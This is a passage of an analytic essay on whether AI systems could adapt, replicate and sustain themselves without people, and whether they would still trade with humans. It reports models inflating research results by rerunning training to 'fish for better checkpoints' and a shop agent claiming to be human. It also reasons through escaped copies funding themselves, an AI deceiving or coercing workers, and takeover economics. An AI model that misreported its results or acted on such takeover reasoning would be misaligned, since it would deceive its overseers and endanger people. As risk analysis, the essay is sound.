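Zhou and Freeman also tested this. When an agent got stuck on a device, the harness started a new one and gave it its predecessor's error logs, notes and failed strategies. Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. The figures in 华尔街见闻, from a six-generation test, show less steady progress, with later generations ranging from 61 to 84 per cent. The researchers also let the small model ask the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but this didn't help because the small model could not work out what to ask.

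Notes are an easy way for an AI to pass on what it has learned. A new copy can start with everything its predecessors wrote down, whereas a child of two plumbers has to learn plumbing from the beginning. But notes about one brand of television box may be useless on another, and any mistakes in the notes get passed on too.

AI models have only recently become better at learning from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that the research group Epoch AI had models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. One board game is a narrow basis for any general claim, but earlier models had barely improved with practice even there.

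### Keeping a business going

A system that supports itself has to combine these abilities for months, among people who may not wish it well. Anthropic tested a small version of this with the evaluation company Andon Labs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude lost money running the shop, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

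Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025. Newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal hurdles and manipulation by people remained serious problems. The weakness exposed by the tungsten cubes matters here because an agent that any customer can talk into a loss will not be able to pay its own rent for long.

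In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on the company's messaging system without going back to the employees for approval. The researchers ran the market four times. This was an easier test of independence than the shop, since the agents bargained with other AI agents rather than with mischievous employees.

Newer models still fall short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. This may change soon, because the length of task that models can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But running a shop also takes good judgement, and a model that works for longer without it may just be cheated more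 often.

### Redesigning itself

The most ambitious way for an AI to adapt is to improve itself. An agent could start with its harness, which is ordinary software that it can rewrite. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) covers a study in which models rewrote the harnesses of game-playing agents. Scores rose on the games the models had used for development. On unfamiliar games, which are the relevant test for a system entering new environments, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −1.44 to 7.35, so the true effect could be zero.

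Changing a model's weights requires training, and models can already run training that people have designed. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt, and Sol found the settings, chose the chips, launched the training and checked that it was running correctly.

Inventing a better training method is harder, as Epoch AI found in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's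 gain on a generous reading, but 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A self-improving system that mistook luck for improvement would install changes that do nothing or do harm.

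Newer models that already knew of the human method still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea, as well as coming up with a new one.

Anthropic's own evidence looks much more impressive. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

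The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its agents with two people working for a week, whereas Epoch compared its models with a published method that is known to work. Sol's 15 per cent result means that a model with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time could not improve the training process much by itself. It does not mean that Sol is 15 per cent as good as a researcher, since most human ideas for training methods would presumably also do badly in Epoch's comparison.

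An escaped copy would have to find that money. The 3,000 hours of chip time would cost $4,500 at the rental price of $1.50 an hour used earlier. A copy that earned $1.50 an hour more than its rent would need about four months to save for one attempt. It would do better to download a newer open-weight model and give it the old model's notes, although the new model might have different goals.

### How much adaptation is enough

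A system can live in many places without redesigning itself. People settled both the Arctic and the Sahara with much the same brains, mostly by making different tools and teaching their children to use them. The copies also don't have to succeed everywhere. If they fail on one of nine types of hardware, they can live on the other eight, just as rats have survived human efforts to get rid of them without adapting to the deep sea.

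Current AI systems meet part of the adaptability requirement. They adjust well to unfamiliar computers and have begun to pass on what they learn, but they cannot yet reliably run a business when people try to trick them, or invent much better versions of themselves.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how a spreading AI would cope with people trying to stop it. They would keep changing its environment by closing accounts, fixing weaknesses and switching machines off, and it would have to adapt faster than they did. The closest thing to a determined human opponent in these tests was an Anthropic employee who tried to get a tungsten cube at a low price, and succeeded in the first phase.

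## Running the physical world without people

Premise 2 is that the system can maintain and extend its physical base without people. If everyone died today, nobody would be left to stop an AI, but its machines would eventually lose power because nobody would be running the power stations. Informed people disagree widely about how long AI will depend on people in this way. Some think the dependence will probably end within ten years, while others think it may never end.

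### What self-sufficiency takes

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a precise version of the condition in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population would be self-sufficient if, were every human to suddenly drop dead, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The population includes the AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them.

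This definition covers equipment as well as ability. An AI that knew everything about power stations would still not meet it if it had no robot to turn the manual valves. Cotra expects the equipment to follow soon after the ability, because AI companies and chip makers would profit from automating their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

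The system would first have to stay switched on. Power lines, cooling pumps and buildings wear out, so it would need robots to inspect, repair and eventually replace them. To grow, it could first make its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once it could make no further gains this way, it would need more chips. It would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and form circuits on the wafers using lithography machines, which print tiny patterns with light. The finished chips would need new buildings and power sources, and the robots doing this work would need their own factories.

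Even a population that never grew would need new chips. The research group AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, at about five to seven years. If $Q$ is the number of chips made each year and $L$ is how long each one lasts, the number in use settles at

$$S = Q \times L.$$

If chips last six years, an AI population running on six million of them would need a million new ones every year to stay the same size.

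The system must also survive unusual events. Cotra mentions shortages of raw materials, heat and pollution from the AI's own industry, and geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can damage power grids. A power network that ran itself for ten years but couldn't recover from a storm in the eleventh would not be self-sufficient.

### Copies on other people's machines

A population of AI copies could be enormous without meeting any of these requirements. An AI worm that spread to a million television boxes would still depend on people to make and power them. Like a tapeworm, it wouldn't need its hosts' consent and might harm them, but it would need them alive. Spreading would make the copies harder to remove, but it wouldn't make them able to run a power station.

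*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes an extreme case of this kind of reproduction. A robot is complete except for a fuse, and another robot of the same design inserts it. The robot that inserted the fuse has "reproduced", but whoever built the other robot did nearly all the work. Installing itself on a distant computer is much harder for an AI than inserting a fuse, as the failure rates in the replication tests show, but the AI still relies on someone else to make the computer.

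### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine might do the building as well. He died before finishing the work, which Arthur Burks completed and published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

People used to argue that no machine could copy itself. The machine would need a description of itself, and since that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

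Von Neumann escaped the regress by having the machine use the description in two different ways. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out the design with a constructor $A$, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier $B$, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller $C$, which runs the other two. If $f(X)$ is the description of a machine $X$, the complete replicator is

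$$(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).$$

It reproduces in three steps.

1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates $f(A+B+C)$ without interpreting it.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows $f(A+B+C)$ and builds a new $A+B+C$.
3. The controller attaches the duplicate description to the new machine.

The offspring is now the same as the parent. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier copies it without interpreting it. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, copying it when they divide and reading it when they make proteins.

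In von Neumann's informal version, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instruction tape calls for that part, and throws it back if not. He later switched to an imaginary checkerboard, whose squares could each be in one of 29 states, because he could prove theorems about it. How hard it is for a machine to reproduce depends on what counts as a part. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, von Neumann advised choosing parts "neither too large nor too small". Reproduction is trivial if a part can be a robot that lacks only a fuse, but the machine's description becomes hopelessly long if the parts are single atoms.

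A model that copies its own weights performs only the copier's part of self-replication. The file specifies how a computer should run the model, but not how to build the computer, the chip plant or the power station. At present, the constructor that builds these is the world economy, which still includes people.

### Closure

Von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts, but the NASA team studied whether a factory could make them from lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a design in which a rocket would land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The designers provisionally assumed the seed would need one year to make its own weight in new equipment.

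The study's central concept was *closure*, the share of parts, energy and information that such a system can supply for itself. Matter closure means it can make all its parts, energy closure that it can power the work, and information closure that it can control the work. A factory with partial closure has to import the rest. Earlier studies of non-replicating space factories had estimated that they could achieve 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, were light but difficult to make.

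Suppose the 100-tonne factory has 96 per cent closure by weight. It must import 4 tonnes for each copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, of which 1,023 are new, so the imports come to

$$4 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 4{,}092 \text{ tonnes}.$$

The tenth doubling alone requires 2,048 tonnes, because the imports needed double with the number of factories. If Earth could send only 100 tonnes a year, the factories could build at most 25 copies a year, however many factories there were. If Earth sent nothing, they could build no working copies, because the machines can't run without bearings.

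The last few per cent are hard to eliminate because any machine that makes the missing parts has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary gave a simple condition for whether the process ever ends. Suppose a design starts with $n$ kinds of part, and making each kind requires $r$ new kinds on average, each of which requires $r$ more. The total is

$$n(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{n}{1-r} \quad \text{if } r < 1.$$

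A list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if $r$ is 0.5 and to 10,000 if $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary pointed out that Earth's whole industrial economy can clearly make all its own machines. Nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

A system doesn't need full closure at the start. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, modelled a lunar industry that starts well short of it. People on Earth land about 12 tonnes of equipment over some 20 years and operate it remotely, while the industry makes a growing share of what it needs. An AI on Earth could follow the same path with human help at every stage, and the people helping might think of it as ordinary investment.

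The lunar designers imagined a factory that dug up its own materials and made its own power while people on Earth supplied the control. Today's AI can supply some of the control but makes neither its materials nor its power. It also runs on microelectronics, the classic example of a "vitamin part", which a self-replicating factory has to import because it can't make it itself.

If an automated economy reached full closure, it might grow very fast. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. It calculates that an economy with the same production methods, but with machines in place of all the workers, could double its output about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years.

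Binder also argued that it would matter less than people think if one task in 20 still needed a human. Everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one, so output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. This holds as long as the workers are alive. If they were gone, that one task would go undone and the whole economy would stop, just as the lunar factory would stop without bearings. An economy could therefore be growing very fast and still be unable to survive the loss of its people.

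### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later essay, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three milestones that capture this difference. Each depends on how an industry's output would change if people, or the AI systems, were removed from it.

- *Adequacy* is the first point at which the industry would produce anything at all without people.
- *Parity* is the first point at which removing the AI systems would reduce progress or output more than removing the people.
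- *Supremacy* is the first point at which removing the people would increase output.

Suppose an industry makes 100 units a year. It has reached adequacy if it would make 5 without people, passed parity if it would make 60 without people and 40 without AI, and reached supremacy if it would make 105 without people. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner can no longer help a computer and only adds to the cost.

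By this standard, farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have made farm workers far more productive than those of the year 1000, but without any people there would be no harvest.

The number of workers left in a factory is a poor guide to whether it could run without people. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plan from the 1970s for an "unmanned" factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750. They also describe a plant that the Japanese firm Fujitsu FANUC planned to open, where robots would build robots "virtually without human intervention", with 100 supervisors. Either factory could have stopped within days if its remaining staff had failed to turn up.

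Production without people could be adequate even if it sustained a much smaller AI population than today's. If chip production were only 1 per cent of its previous level, then by the formula above the number of chips in use would also fall to about 1 per cent and stay there. The smaller population could survive if the chip plants could run at such a low rate and the system could keep them in repair.

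Cotra applied the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, power stations and everything else that AI systems run on. She thought research was very close to adequacy and might conceivably have reached it already. Premise 2 depends on production, where progress has been slower. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median forecasts as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Its own medians were early 2031 and late 2034, and the second also covers the ability to win wars. These estimates had changed a moderate amount in the previous week, so the exact dates don't deserve much weight.

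### The debate between Cotra and Lee

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a June 2026 debate about these forecasts between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never happen at 10 to 20 per cent.

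Lee argued that it is easier for a robot to learn to dance than to pick something up without crushing it, because human hands have many touch sensors and make very fine movements. Cotra thought the main problem with current robots was more likely their brains than their bodies.

Binder's essay supports Cotra on this point. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work if something intelligent controls them. An AI could also redesign the work to suit its hands, for instance by mounting a drill directly on a robot's arm. Lee conceded something similar when he suggested people could give the world's machines bigger knobs.

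Repair was a more serious difficulty. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Six years before the debate, Lee saw Starship's robots delivering lunch to students and wrote that such robots might soon be everywhere. The company had grown a lot since then, but the robots were still not everywhere, and he suspected that maintenance costs were part of the reason.

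Breakdowns would be fatal if repairing a robot took more hours of robot labour than it works between failures. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between failures and each failure takes other robots 30 hours to fix. The robots then spend 30 per cent of their working time on repairs and have 70 per cent left for everything else. If each repair takes 120 hours, they can't keep up even if they do nothing else, and the population shrinks. Unreliable robots can therefore support a self-sufficient system as long as they are easy to repair. Lee's commercial examples are weaker evidence here, because a machine economy with no human customers doesn't need to make a profit. But somebody would have to build the first several million robots while people were still around, and buyers would want a good reason to pay for them.

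Lee then asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan have *tacit knowledge*, know-how that nobody has written down, such as the settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is so valuable. She added that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

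The first reply depends on how much there is to gain from automating a chip plant. Collier thought the incentive was obvious, given the demand for chips and the shortage of trained workers outside Taiwan. Lee suspected that the plants had already automated most routine tasks, leaving people to fix whatever went wrong. If so, the remaining work is the hardest to automate. Neither had figures. Cotra wanted someone to find out how much physical work people still do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for most of the leading AI firms, and at each other stage of production.

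Lee's best argument was that the physical tasks people do are scattered across many places. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and fix machines in remote mines. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but if the last 1 per cent needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. He expected companies to keep pairing cheap, specialised robots with a few people, because this usually costs less than a robot that can do everything.

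That is a good reason to expect people to remain useful for a long time, but it probably overstates how many an AI would need. Many of those cables carry films to people's homes, and an AI with no human customers could let them fail. Binder notes that a machine economy can grow without replacing doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The AI would need only the mines, cables and factories that its own production depended on, though nobody has listed them.

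Cotra guessed that sustaining the world's AI population now takes tens of millions of people. She wanted researchers to track the number over time so they could see how close AI was to self-sufficiency long before it became self-sufficient.

### How many robots there are

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he was wrong. The number is rising. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

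Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

Most of the robots are not doing work that would keep an AI running. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's finding that 69 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year went to research and education, performances and displays, and government uses such as centres that collect training data, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown, in which 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics. Together, those shares amount to about 4,000 of some 22,000 robots, compared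 with Cotra's tens of millions of people.

The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because robots can work around the clock. About 4.8 million robots could match the hours of 20 million people who each work 40 hours a week, if the robots were as fast and never broke down. IDC expects more than 750,000 robots to be shipped in 2030. Denain and Rivière thought that 5 to 10 million a year was plausible by the end of 2030, but only if robots became useful enough to cause a massive surge in demand at the end of 2027. The main bottleneck would be precision gearboxes for the joints, since the world currently makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

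On these figures, the number of robot bodies could stop being the main obstacle in the early 2030s, but the robots' usefulness and repair are much harder to predict. Even in the fast scenario, Denain and Rivière assumed that people would run the factories, and that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

### Why killing everyone today would be suicide

Premise 2 is false today, and AI Impacts drew a reassuring conclusion from that. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looked at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts replied that an AI that killed everyone now would probably doom itself, because it would lose the people who run the grid, make spare parts and manufacture GPUs, along with their knowledge.

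A very capable AI might expect to work out the missing skills afterwards, but its future would then depend on abilities it had never tested. Suppose rebuilding the supply chain takes 50 steps and the AI has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. If any failure is final, its chance of success is only about 61 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

Failures might not be final, though. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it ignored obvious ways to make the problem easier. One is to ration chips. Suppose six million GPUs survived and the AI ran only 100,000 at a time, replacing the whole set every six years. The stock would last 360 years if unused chips kept well in storage. The AI would still need electricity and working robots, but it would have a long time to learn to make chips.

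AI Impacts also considered whether an AI might practise the skills beforehand, and thought that people would notice, because a chip plant is harder to hide than intentions are. But on Cotra's forecast, companies would ask the AI to run chip plants and power stations because that was profitable, so it could test every skill it needed openly and with their approval.

The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, as AI Impacts acknowledged. An AI that did not care about next year would have no reason to worry about spare parts. It would also have less reason to seize power, though people sometimes commit murder-suicide, and an AI might do the equivalent.

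Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion from a study of how an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he listed four things the AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the first attack, and it would have to kill the survivors after society had collapsed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI that had already taken control could wait, relying on people until it no longer needed them.

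The reply is correct, and it limits what the suicide argument can show. A far-sighted AI has a strong reason not to kill everyone while it depends on them, but that reason weakens with each power station and chip plant that can run without staff.

### Between dependence and independence

An AI that still needed human workers, willing or not, might manage with unskilled ones. Cotra asked Lee to imagine people wearing head cameras and earpieces while an AI with all the expertise told them what to do. Lee agreed that this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

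Cotra thought a few thousand human workers might be enough if millions of robots did the rest, while Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. An AI might be able to guard, bribe or deceive a few thousand people in one place. Controlling tens of millions across every continent would be more like running an empire, which human governments have done, but not in secret. Cotra also thought AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for essential physical work.

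The other way to overcome the shortage of robots would be to do without them. Cotra suggested that AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In her January essay, she imagined AI eventually running inside machines similar to bacteria, which would replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would make closure much easier, because a bacterium makes nearly all its own parts from simple chemicals.

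Lee accepted that a clever enough AI would probably find something of the kind, but thought it might take decades. He pointed out that people have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in many ways, but are nowhere near building an artificial bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. Bacteria prove that physics allows very small self-sufficient replicators, but they don't show how quickly anyone could design one that also ran an AI. The laboratories for that research would also need power, supplies and, at least at first, human technicians.

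## Whether people would still be worth trading with

Contrary to premise 3, a system that could run every mine and power station by itself might still gain by paying people to do some of the work. The usual argument against the premise comes from the English economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

### Comparative advantage

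Making one thing means giving up the chance to make another. Someone has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they give up less to do it than their trading partner would. For example, suppose an AI and a person can both make computer chips and repair robots.

| | Chips in an hour | Repairs in an hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 chip |
| Person | 1 | 2 | half a chip |

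The AI is far better than the person at both making chips and doing repairs, but it makes one fewer chip for each repair it does. In an hour, the person can either make one chip or do two repairs, so both sides gain if the AI gives the person between half a chip and one chip per repair. At three quarters of a chip, the person gets 1.5 chips for an hour of repairs, and the AI ends up with half a chip more than if it had done those repairs itself.

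This doesn't guarantee the person a living. The AI won't pay more than one chip for a repair, so a person who makes two repairs an hour earns at most 2 chips. If keeping and supervising that person costs 3 chips an hour, the repairs don't cover the cost and the trade ends. When this is true of a whole industry, that industry has reached what Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, calls supremacy.

Supervision could be a large part of the cost of hiring people. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 blog post, compares hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Most parents would turn down the toddler's help even if it were free.

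An AI that became ten times better at both jobs would still trade at most one chip for a repair. If it became ten times better only at making chips, doing a repair itself would mean making 10 fewer chips, so a person could earn up to 20 chips an hour doing repairs. People therefore do well if AI improves fastest at the work it values most and more slowly at the work it might hire people for.

### Chips or energy

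Measuring an AI's labor in hours is misleading, because it can copy itself and do several jobs at once. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that whether an AI gains from trading with people depends on what limits the number of copies. They imagine an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task this involves. If it is short of chips, every chip that controls a repair robot is unavailable for finding primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI can hire them to look after its servers and pay them with something it can produce with little computation, such as a vaccine formula.

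If the AI is short of energy, trading with people for repairs would not be worthwhile, because the AI would use less energy doing the repairs itself than people need to survive. Salib and Goldstein conclude that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

A self-sufficient AI might start in the first situation and move into the second. It can make more chips if it has energy, materials and factories, so a chip shortage may last only until the factories make enough. Salib and Goldstein point out that it might also end an energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors. People would be safest if energy stayed plentiful while chips stayed scarce, but the theory of trade doesn't ensure that.

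### Wages when computers can do everything

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, has worked out what might happen to wages in such an economy. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin say his work may formalize the hope that AI would trade with people much as people might trade with ants.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do any job with enough computing power and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Economic growth depends on *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, but can continue without more *supplementary* work, such as live entertainment. Under these assumptions, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating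 it would waste computing power.

In the simplest case, computers do at least some of every job and all workers have the same skills. Total output is then

$$Y = A(Q + cH),$$

where $Q$ is the supply of computing power, $H$ is the number of workers, $c$ is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and $A$ is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker earns $Ac$, the value of the computing power they save. If it takes $50 worth of computing to do an hour of a nurse's work, the nurse earns $50 an hour.

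Labour's share of income is

$$\frac{cH}{Q + cH}.$$

People's share of all income is a half when computers can do as much work as all the people, and 1 per cent when computers can do 99 times as much. The share approaches zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations a second, against at most about $10^{18}$ for a human brain. At those figures, eight billion people would earn less than one part in $10^{26}$ of all income.

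A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good wage. But for premise 3, the formula implies that an AI that owned the computers would gain nothing from having people around, even while it paid them well. If every worker vanished, output would fall by $AcH$, which is exactly what the workers were earning, and the owners of the computers would still receive $AQ$.

This is consistent with Ricardo's theory. Restrepo notes that the theory never required both sides to specialise, and that a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. In the chip example, the AI gained because it bought each repair for less than the one chip it would have given up to do the repair itself. But a large AI economy needs far more repairs than people can supply, so it does some itself. The price then rises to one chip per repair, and people get the entire gain from trade.

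Premise 3 could therefore come true without wages falling to zero. But it is true only in the limit. As long as there is an essential job that computers can't do, the people who can do it earn extra, and losing them would badly damage the economy.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competitive employers would have to pay them at least as much. This argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that people own the land as well as their labour, so their combined income would still rise.

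In a published *Discussion* of the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They note that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth. They also doubt that computers could replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle. But a population of AI systems might not want to watch human athletes, and athletes would then lose that protection. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI trained on human writing could come to prefer that people do certain jobs.

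### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that people might lose their place in production as horses did when tractors arrived. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports more than 24 million horses and mules on American farms in 1910, an average of three or four per farm. The number rose to almost 26 million in 1920, then fell by about 87 per cent to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. In Britain, the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways had taken over long-distance haulage, and fell below 2 million by 1924.

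Horses could still pull ploughs as well as ever after tractors arrived, and at a low enough price a farmer with a tractor could have found jobs for them. But a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres a year, and by 1915 American horses and mules were using about 93 million acres of cropland. Once a tractor could do the work, farmers could use that land to grow food for people instead. Like the person who earns less than 2 chips an hour and needs 3 to live on, the horses did work that was worth less than their upkeep.

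A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that if AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and costs less, it makes more sense to use the resources that keep people alive on producing more AI labour. Another commenter agreed, but called perfect substitution "a very big if".

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The horse population fell over nearly four decades, which didn't require mass slaughter because farmers could breed fewer foals. Unlike horses, people also own land, houses and shares in the companies that make AI, so someone whose labour is worth nothing can live on rent or dividends for as long as others respect their property. The horse comparison is therefore a good argument that wages could fall below the cost of living, but it doesn't show that people would starve.

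### Taking instead of trading

Property protects people only if the stronger side can't take it or chooses not to. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to people who expect comparative advantage to keep humanity safe. He accepted the theory and worked through an example in which two countries trade hot dogs for buns and both save hours of labour. But he objected that the theory assumes both countries' workers continue to exist.

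Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded with the people who lived there and left them their land. Yudkowsky argues that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land was. Ricardo's theory compares trading with not trading, and does not address whether either is more profitable than conquest. Likewise, people's labour would not necessarily be worth more to an AI than the land or sunlight they use.

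*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the argument's assumption fails when one side can't refuse a bad offer. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade wine and cloth, and either can refuse and make both goods at home. In the post's variation, England conquers Portugal. England would still want each country to do the work it is relatively good at, so comparative advantage would still determine who makes the wine. But Portugal could no longer refuse, and England would decide how much wine the Portuguese got to drink.

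People could therefore be useful to an AI without being better off. In the chip example, the AI could take the person's two repairs and give back only enough food to keep them working. If feeding and guarding the person took more resources than the repairs were worth, the AI would gain more by taking the land and doing without the worker.

### Making peace pay

But conquest uses up resources, destroys some of what both sides want, and may fail. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could make peace more profitable than conquest, even for an AI with goals of its own.

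Salib and Goldstein begin with today's law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the AI can predict this. They represent the conflict with made-up payoffs.

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

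Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce the treaty.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court would enforce the deal. In their model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can repeat it. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

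That total makes the result look sturdier than it is. Past profits are no reason to keep trading, so before every exchange the AI has to compare an attack with the trade still to come. Suppose it values each exchange at a fraction $d$ of the one before, because it is impatient or because the arrangement might collapse. All future trade is then worth

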